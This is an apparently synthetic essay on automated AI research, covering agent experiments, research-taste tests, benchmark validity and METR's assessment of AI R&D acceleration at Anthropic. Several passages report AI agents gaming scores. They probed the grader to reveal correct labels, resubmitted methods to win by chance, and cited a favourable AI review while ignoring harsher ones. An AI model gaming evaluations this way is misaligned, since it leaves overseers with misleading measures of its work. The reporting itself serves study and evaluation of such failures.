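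In the main task, a small model labels pairs of chatbot answers according to which one people would prefer, and makes many mistakes. A larger model must learn from these labels and end up more accurate than its teacher. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

PGR stands for "performance gap recovered", and the ceiling is the accuracy the student would reach if it learned from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. The student would then be right about 67% of the time with a PGR of 0.23, and about 89% of the time with a PGR of 0.97.

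Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, which scored 0.75, uses the larger model's internal representations to find similar examples and favours examples whose labels match those of similar ones. Wen and colleagues found this idea "alien", though most of the others were simple and intuitive.

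The human baseline is rather weak. The two researchers were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent their own. The agents could also submit as many solutions as they wanted and see the score each time, so they had many chances to fit their methods to that test. People also helped by giving each agent a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and scored lower.

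The agents' ideas did not always work in new settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on new data, with some retuning but no changes to the method. The best idea worked for judging both maths answers and programs. The other worked for maths but failed on programs, because it relied on the larger model already being fairly good at the task. They then tested an idea on the company's production system, with the model Sonnet 4. The idea had scored 0.78 earlier, but here it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted it poorly, since they tried only one way of getting the model's initial opinion.

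The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One was to change the answer to a single example and see whether the score rose or fell, which revealed the correct label. On the maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they hardly needed the teacher. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on, but none of them had predicted these tricks.

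### Reducing known faults in AI models

A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small open model and sharing their findings. A training run took about half an hour on one processor.

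Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The agents' score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that retraining closed. Improving a model from 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would score 0.25. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

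The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top-ranked methods beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, and some submitted two. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Running the model cost about $4 an hour per agent, while each researcher earned $150 an hour.

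The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, though, and Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. The agents had little to beat on three of the seven faults, because no human idea scored above zero on them without harming the model's other abilities.

Starting with a human idea did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own. Wen and colleagues did find that directions from people helped, but those directions served mainly to keep nine agents from all trying the same thing. The agents in Chen and colleagues' later study also had newer models and started with a shared survey of the literature.

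The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts.

They also had Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and raised the model's score on a behavioural safety audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. The audit covered only the ten faults, so the close scores do not show that the two versions are almost equally safe.

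### Peer review and published methods

Developers have also tested AI research by sending AI-written papers to reviewers who do not know who wrote them. The best-known case is the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that was later the subject of a paper in *Nature*. Its makers chose three papers from a larger number it had written and submitted them to a workshop at a 2025 AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Because the three were hand-picked, one in three is not the system's normal success rate.

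Peer review is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a weak paper had a one in four chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted three such papers would have a 58% chance of having at least one accepted (1 − 0.75³). An acceptance also reveals little about how often the system fails.

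*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, February 2026) scores agents with code instead of reviewers. It uses five published papers that earned special recognition at major conferences. It keeps each paper's data, scoring code and older methods but removes the new method, and the agent has to find its own way to improve on the older ones. An agent running on GPT-5 succeeded in only 1 of 15 runs. That result is old, though, and newer models did far better than GPT-5 in TasteVal.

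A newer, similar test suggests that the difficulty remains. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presented early results from InnovationEval, in which agents try to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and the models in the test had never seen the paper describing it. The best attempts by recent leading models achieved 15% of its improvement, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time.

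InnovationEval has used only one technique so far, and people chose it because it had worked. Most human researchers trying to improve training with the same budget would probably not have found anything as good. The test therefore compares typical AI attempts with a human success, and is weaker evidence of how AI would compare with a typical human attempt.

Reports from inside OpenAI also suggest that people still come up with most of the new ideas, although this may be changing. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the company's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

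### What the successful projects had in common

| Project | Model | Feedback during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Opus 4.6 | A score for each submission | 0.97, against 0.23 for people |
| Ten known faults | Opus 4.8 | A score for each method | Beat the best human idea on all seven faults compared |
| Personas and TabPFN | Opus 4.8 | Its own experiments and AI reviews | Both papers rejected |
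| ResearchGym | GPT-5 | A score on the paper's own measure | Improvement in 1 of 15 runs |

Opus 4.8 was used in both the successes and the failures, so the model's general ability can't be the whole explanation. The amount of engineering can't be either, because in an earlier experiment a similar agent with the older Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app on its own (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*).

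Much of the difference in how well agents do seems to come from whether they get a quick and fairly reliable score. When Chen and colleagues' agents had a bad idea, they lost about half an hour of training and got a low score, so they knew to try something else. They could make about 150 attempts per fault. The TabPFN agent had to decide whether a failed test meant that the idea was bad or that the test was too small, and it usually decided the idea was bad. Wen and colleagues noticed that their agents tended to check an idea with a small experiment before committing to it, and thought this made them resemble expert researchers. But in the shadow evaluations, much the same habit led agents to drop promising ideas too early.

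Wen and colleagues question whether research needs taste, since a wide enough variety of ideas might be enough. Their results support this for problems that already have a good way to score results. But choosing how to score results takes judgement. Chen and colleagues selected several benchmarks for each fault, and found that when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The people who put the benchmarks together had therefore done a difficult part of the research. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck.

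Having a score to improve is not always enough for agents to succeed, as ResearchGym and InnovationEval show. GPT-5's weakness may explain the ResearchGym result, but InnovationEval used recent models. The agents that reduced known faults could get far with variations on published methods. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their attempts built on the same basic technique. InnovationEval requires something closer to an invention, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no inventions among the TasteVal submissions they checked.

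These projects differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having a score. The successful ones used teams of five or nine agents and only had to beat a number, while the shadow evaluations required a paper that would convince specialists. A cleaner test would give the same agent the same question with and without a score. TasteVal came closest with a variant that hid the scoring, in which Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half.

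Someone could turn the TabPFN question into a scored task by collecting tables of data that had changed in real life and measuring how well an alarm performs on them. An agent might do well on that task, but a person would already have chosen the data, which is the choice the agent got wrong.

Many questions in safety research are hard to turn into a score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated work on such questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a system is safe. The shadow evaluations give a small example of how that might happen. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports, although the other reviews they received were much more negative. The people who caught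 the errors had spent months on the same questions, and a laboratory that automates its research will often have no one like that to ask.

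## Do scores on different benchmarks reflect one general ability?

Research judgement is expensive and difficult to test. A human attempt at TasteVal cost about $9,000, and TASTE yielded only 92 usable questions. Coding and maths scores, by contrast, are published for almost every new model. If one general ability explains all these scores, forecasters can estimate a model's research taste from its coding score. But if separate abilities happen to be improving together, that estimate could fail once one of them improves more slowly than the others.

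### What makes a test valid

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and psychologists check this in several ways. A valid test of research taste would cover all the important parts of taste (content validity). TasteVal does not, because it leaves out problem selection. A valid test's scores would also correlate with scores on other taste tests (convergent validity), and less with scores on tests of other abilities, such as coding (discriminant validity). Finally, its scores would predict which models go on to do better research (predictive validity).

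Few benchmark developers check all of this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is an Oxford-led review in which 29 experts examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, found by searching 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, 35% compared it with similar benchmarks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

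At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on whatever questions were easy to obtain, which can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME, a school maths competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score may not predict how well it does on problems with awkward numbers.

Bean and colleagues had to make many judgement calls, and two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The papers in their review date from 2024 or earlier, before the tests of research taste. TasteVal would do well on several of their criteria, since it has a clear definition, a human baseline and uncertainty intervals. But Jaffe and Sherburn provide no evidence of predictive validity, which would require showing that models with higher multipliers produce better research at a company.

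### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known attempt to measure general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI and researchers at Google DeepMind. No single benchmark is enough to compare models released years apart, because early models score near zero on hard tests and recent ones score near 100% on easy tests.

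Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the solution, which comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

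A statistical program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. Models tested on several benchmarks allow it to compare models that were tested on different ones. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and the program can then estimate the capability of a newer model tested only on the second.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an index value is meaningful only when compared with others. As a rough guide, Epoch AI says that when the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete.

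The formula gives each model only one capability, so the index cannot reveal a second one. But the formula predicts individual scores well, which it would not do if models' strengths varied widely from subject to subject.

### Evidence for one factor and for several

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks on the same subject and not much lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks on different subjects.

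Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum captures about half of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. SimpleBench, which tests common sense, has a weight of 0.27, slightly more than the 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. So common sense, at least the kind SimpleBench measures, has improved along with the other abilities the benchmarks test.

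A second, much smaller factor barely stood out from noise. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating computers, but weaker at vision and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls the factor "Claudiness". It probably reflects what Anthropic chose to work on.

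In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found an even stronger general factor, which captured 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. With that factor removed, scores on competition maths still correlated with scores on graduate-level science, and scores on school arithmetic with scores on short programming tasks. This suggests that reasoning through hard problems and carrying out routine procedures are partly separate abilities.

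Removing the general factor left most other pairs of tests negatively correlated. Krakauer takes some of these results as real trade-offs between abilities, but arithmetic explains much of the pattern. The general factor weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one test must be below zero on others. With five tests, that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the reported average of −0.24.

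Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) also had trouble telling abilities apart in a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with one another, so the two labels may describe much the same thing. One part of the study compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, and found that the scoring method affected how tests ranked models more than the subject did. Tests in which another AI model grades free-form answers ranked models similarly even when their subjects differed.

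Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models. The open models in the study by Desai and colleagues ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and models as large as the largest beat models as small as the smallest at nearly everything. Comparing old models with new ones also increases the agreement.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so developers who improve it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) still listed which explanation is correct as an open question.

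Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. These can show that a model is better at maths than its general score would suggest. But they cannot show whether maths has improved faster than other abilities, because, as *Domain-specific ECI* explains, Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

### How a shared trend can mislead

An invented example shows how two unrelated abilities can look like one. Suppose a company releases five models, six months apart, and scores each one from 0 to 100 on coding and research taste. The table shows how far each model's scores are above or below the straight-line trend over time for that ability.

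| Model | Coding score | Compared with trend | Taste score | Compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | +4 | 18 | −2 |
| B | 38 | −2 | 29 | +4 |
| C | 46 | −4 | 30 | 0 |
| D | 58 | −2 | 31 | −4 |
| E | 74 | +4 | 42 | +2 |

Both scores rose because the company worked on both coding and taste. The correlation between them is 0.90, which most people would take as good evidence of a common cause. But the correlation between the two columns of differences is exactly zero, so a model that is unusually good at coding for its release date is no more likely than any other to have unusually good taste.

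The coding score is still useful for some predictions. If the company keeps improving both abilities at the same pace, a sixth model with a higher coding score will probably have better taste too. But the company could instead train model C only on coding until it scores 74, the same as model E. A straight line fitted to the five models would then predict a taste score of about 41 for model C, but its actual score could still be 30. The prediction would fail because the company had improved coding without improving taste.

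But when Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from the real scores on each of the five benchmarks, the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. The general factor still captured 77% of the variation. Something besides the release date must therefore connect these scores.

Whatever the scores have in common need not be a single ability. Large and small models often come out at the same time, and a large model tends to be better at everything, perhaps only because its developer spent more on every part of its training. Also, if progress on all the tests sped up at once, a straight line fits poorly, and the misfit makes the remaining differences look related. None of the five benchmarks tests research taste, so the result covers only the abilities that coding, maths and science questions measure.

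### Research taste and general ability

Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's compute multiplier in TasteVal with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Up to December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7-point rise in the index score. Since GPT-5.2 came out that month, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise (interval 3.1 to 8.8).

Anyone who had estimated taste from general ability in late 2025 would soon have been badly wrong, because the old and new rates give very different predictions. GPT-5.2 has an index of 153.5 and a multiplier of 0.28. For a model ten points higher, the old rate gives a multiplier of about 0.44, less than half as efficient as the best human experts. The new rate gives about 1.26, which is more efficient than those experts.

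With separate trends before and after the break, the index accounts for 95% of the variation in the multiplier (on a logarithmic scale), but the release date accounts for 96%. As in the invented example, the index may add little information about a model's taste beyond its release date, so its close fit may not be strong evidence that taste depends on general ability.

The growth rates also suggest a loose connection between the multiplier and general ability. After the break, the multiplier grew more than four times as fast, with its doubling time falling from 14 months to 3. Dividing the index points gained in each period by the number of months suggests that general ability sped up much less, from about 1.1 points a month to about 1.5.

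Part of the break could come from how capability is measured. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same gain in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A point near the top of the index may likewise represent a different gain from one lower down. The compute multiplier can also exaggerate an acceleration. Final scores in TasteVal show no clear break.

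### What the forecasts assume

The AI Futures Model treats taste as a separate ability, and one of its inputs is how fast taste improves as general ability grows. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, chose settings that imply taste doubles about every eight index points. Replacing this with the 4.6 points that Jaffe and Sherburn measured raised the model's estimated chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%, and of superintelligence before 2030 from 46% to 69%.

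The calculation assumes that the recent trend will continue, that it also holds at leading companies, and that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, such as problem selection, will improve equally fast.

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied a model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI progress sustains itself if each index point makes research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimated about 9%, without counting better taste. At one doubling per 4.6 points, each point also makes experimental computing go about 16% further (2^(1/4.6) ≈ 1.16). With this added, progress sustains itself if the return to researcher quality (how much research gains from better researchers) is above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put that return between 0.15 and 0.3.

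However, this holds only for a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If people still receive a third of the spending, the return has to be in the upper half of that range, and the loop fails completely once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. The calculation therefore describes what would happen after full automation, and is not evidence that taste is good enough to get there.

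The hardest assumption to defend is that problem selection will keep pace. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, the compute multiplier in TasteVal rose from 0.12 to 1.29. Baig and colleagues had the same two models judge research proposals on TASTE, and neither did clearly better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, another leader on agentic tests, didn't either.

If TasteVal and TASTE both measured a single ability called research taste, their results should agree better than this. The disagreement may come partly from TASTE, which is too small to detect gradual progress and uses a few researchers' opinions as the correct answers. The format could also matter, since a model makes one choice between two texts in TASTE but can learn from dozens of results in TasteVal. But the simplest explanation may be that choosing a project and choosing the next experiment are different abilities. In that case, a forecast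 based on TasteVal would overestimate how quickly research as a whole could be automated.

### How to tell one ability from several

The most direct test would be for a company to train a copy of a model further, only on coding tasks, and compare it with the original on TasteVal. If the copy's taste improved about as much as it usually does in a new generation with the same gain in coding, the two abilities would have a common basis. If only coding improved, the correlation between the two across ordinary releases would be mostly due to how companies train models.

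Researchers outside AI companies have to use existing models. They could compare models of similar size released in the same few months, or remove the effects of size and date statistically. Either method needs many models: even if the remaining correlation between coding and taste were 0.5, a study would need about 29 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20, many of them closely related. *The Tasteful Agent*, which found a correlation of 0.63 between programming scores and choosing research directions, tested only 11.

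Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that no developer could have trained for, and checking whether the scores still correlate with general ability. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what is in the training data.

The much older GPT-4o beat GPT-6 Astra on ArchitectureIQ's architecture questions, so at least one skill useful in research has not followed the general trend.

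### Tests that overstate ability

A benchmark can also become less valid after its release, because its questions may end up in the training data and a model may then remember answers instead of working them out. This is a particular risk for the 38% of benchmarks that, according to Bean and colleagues, reuse questions from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

Developers can also train a model to raise its benchmark scores without improving the underlying ability as much, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more than others, so the index may overrate those models. Developers may also report only their best scores, a bias Epoch AI reduces by adding results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. These extra results don't correct for benchmaxxing, because a model trained to do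 well on a particular benchmark will do well whoever runs it.

Benchmaxxing is the real-world equivalent of training model C only on coding. It raises the measured score without the improvement in other abilities that forecasters have come to expect, so the past correlation between scores becomes misleading.

Even a sound benchmark eventually saturates: the best models all score close to the maximum. By Epoch AI's formula, a model 20 index points above the difficulty of a benchmark like ARC-AGI should score 98.5%, and one 30 points above should score 99.8%. Ten index points is a large difference in ability, but here it changes the score by only 1.3 percentage points, which chance can easily hide. Scores on the benchmark then stop correlating with scores on harder tests, and researchers could mistake this for evidence of a separate ability.

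### Tests that understate ability

Faulty questions can have the opposite effect, as they did in SciCode, a benchmark in which models write numerical code for research problems in fields such as physics and biology. By mid-2026 the leading models all scored around 60% or a little less on its individual steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than its predecessor, so AI seemed to have reached a limit in scientific programming.

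For *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had specialists rework all 65 SciCode test problems. The specialists found 263 defects, 192 of which made the benchmark reject correct answers. One problem asks the solver to split a matrix into two factors, Q and R, in a standard way. Flipping the signs of Q's last column and R's last diagonal entry leaves the product unchanged, so both versions are correct, but the test accepted only one. Most of the 192 defects took expert knowledge to spot, which may be why they lasted so long.

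The scoring made the damage worse. Each problem has several steps, and a model gets credit for the whole problem only if every step passes, so one faulty step is enough to fail a perfect solution. Hu and colleagues dropped one problem that had no unique answer, corrected the others and tested 12 models on both versions:

| Model | Problems solved, original | Problems solved, corrected |
|---|---|---|
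| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 25.0% | 78.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.6% | 70.3% |

Corrections can make a test too easy, for instance by giving away part of the solution. Hu and colleagues say they added only what a problem needed to have a single right answer. They also made some lenient tests stricter, and a second expert checked every change.

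The defects had distorted the models' ranking as well as their scores. After the corrections, Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the original and corrected results is only about 0.3, far below the 0.68 that Epoch AI found between benchmarks on entirely different subjects. The comparison is a little unfair, because these models are close in ability and most had only one attempt, so chance alone would change some places. But a researcher who found that the original SciCode ranked models differently from other coding tests could easily have concluded that scientific programming was a separate skill, when faulty grading had caused the difference.

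The corrected benchmark is already close to saturation when models receive the background notes that experts wrote for each problem. Three leading models solved 78 to 91% of the problems with the notes and 52 to 66% without them, which is closer to real research. On one problem, all three used the textbook version of a set of equations, although the problem explicitly stated an unusual version. Models in ArchitectureIQ made a similar mistake when they kept choosing the network that is usually best, although the data called for another.

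## Do rising scores mean faster AI research inside the companies?

If high scores in coding and maths indicate research ability, the companies with the highest-scoring models should now be doing research faster than before. Outsiders can rarely check this, because AI companies keep their newest models and most of their findings secret. In 2026 Anthropic let METR look more closely than outsiders usually can.

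### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from August 12 to October 29. According to Mowshowitz, who reprints large parts of the report, they could see evidence including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, internal surveys, and counts of new code. They also interviewed about 15 employees. In return, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. The report says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

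The main remaining figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project, who had also seen the unpublished evidence, judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

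The result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The result also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5 because METR's includes newer, unreleased models. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

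Anthropic's own accounts are consistent with this. In August, its public report described a significant speedup from AI that fell short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version stated this with less certainty. Its central estimate was a factor of just under two, and METR calculated from one of the indicators in that version that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 with Opus 5.5. OpenAI has described a goal rather than a measured speedup, saying it is making "strong progress" towards a model that can advance AI research by March 2028.

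The size of the speedup surprised some specialists. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. At least by this measure, taking the rising test scores at face value would have produced a better forecast.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's models are now improving 1.9 times as fast as they used to. On the simplest reading of METR's estimate, AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, so without AI they would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as they used to.

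Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full version. Readers still have the claim about training compute, plus interviews and surveys that METR considers consistent with a doubling.

Karthik Tadepalli objected on November 28 that METR had ruled out only one kind of computing. Training compute goes into the final models, while experiments use a separate supply, which a company has good reason to expand once AI gives its researchers more ideas to test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

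*L*^0.55 · *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing available for experiments. Suppose AI makes the researchers four times as productive and the company also gives them four times as much computing for experiments. Progress becomes four times as fast. Without the extra computing, it would have become only about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the growth in experimental computing gets its due.

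The two estimates partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra processors only because AI had made them worth buying, AI also indirectly caused the part of the speedup that came from them. If the company would have bought them anyway, Tadepalli's lower share is the better estimate of how much AI's research ability has contributed.

Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own." He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

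### Benchmarks on both sides of the test

Using AECI to test the prediction is somewhat circular. The prediction was that models with high benchmark scores would speed up research, and the main public evidence that research has sped up is that benchmark scores have risen faster.

A faster rise in the index could mislead, because it can happen even if neither the people nor the models have got any better at choosing problems. A model that programs well can help its developer write thousands of new training tasks with automatic checks, and training on these tasks raises the next model's coding and maths scores. As an invented example, take a simple index in which coding and maths have 60% of the weight. If those scores improve 2.5 times as fast as before and everything else keeps its old pace, the index rises 1.9 times as fast (0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1), the same as the figure for Anthropic.

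METR acknowledges that an index made of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Higher scores also don't always mean an equal gain in useful work. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks that had passed the tests.

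But the reasoning is only partly circular, because a high score today does not guarantee that scores will rise faster next year. If coding ability had not helped develop models, Anthropic's scores could have kept rising at the old rate. So METR's finding supports the narrower prediction that models good at checkable tasks help a company build models that are even better at those tasks. Testing whether they also speed up the rest of research requires other measures.

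### Discoveries, revenue and loss

In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for faster progress in public records of discoveries, some of which go back decades. They found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws, some in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in algorithmic efficiency. AI agents collected the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that it probably still contains mistakes.

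| Record | Earlier pace | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 in 2025 | 39 by August 5, 2026 |
| Security flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by August 4, 2026 |
| New combinatorics papers on a preprint server | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July 2026 |
| Speed gain per release of Gurobi, an optimisation program | 13%, 8.6% and 13.1% in 2022–2024 | 0.6% in 2025 |
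| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | No sign of acceleration |

AI seems to have increased the number of security flaws found more than the number of important ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws grew by 45% compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%. Some of this gap may close later, because attacks can come months or years after a flaw is discovered. The mathematical part of the study is already out of date, since it predates OpenAI's large release of results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

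The records of algorithms matter most for AI research, because making programs more efficient is a large part of it. Cunningham and Rush examined seven series, including the NanoGPT speedrun, and none showed a clear change of pace. They found this puzzling, given how many individual improvements AI systems had made. Companies may now be finding more improvements but keeping them secret. Alternatively, people may have spent far more money on using AI to look for security flaws than for better algorithms, or algorithms may be harder for AI to improve. The public record doesn't rule out any of these explanations, so it neither confirms nor contradicts METR's findings at Anthropic.

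Revenue depends on what customers will pay for, not on benchmark scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. Todd shows that combined growth can speed up even when no single company's growth does. OpenAI has grown by 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic by about 10 times, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. For example, if one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7 times in the first year and 4.9 times in the second.

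Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of research progress. OpenAI published a record of it in November. The loss is measured on text the model has not seen, so a developer can't lower it just by training on tasks that resemble a benchmark. But you can't tell from a falling loss who came up with the ideas behind it, and according to OpenAI's own pretraining researchers, it was still mostly people.

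### Twelve times as productive?

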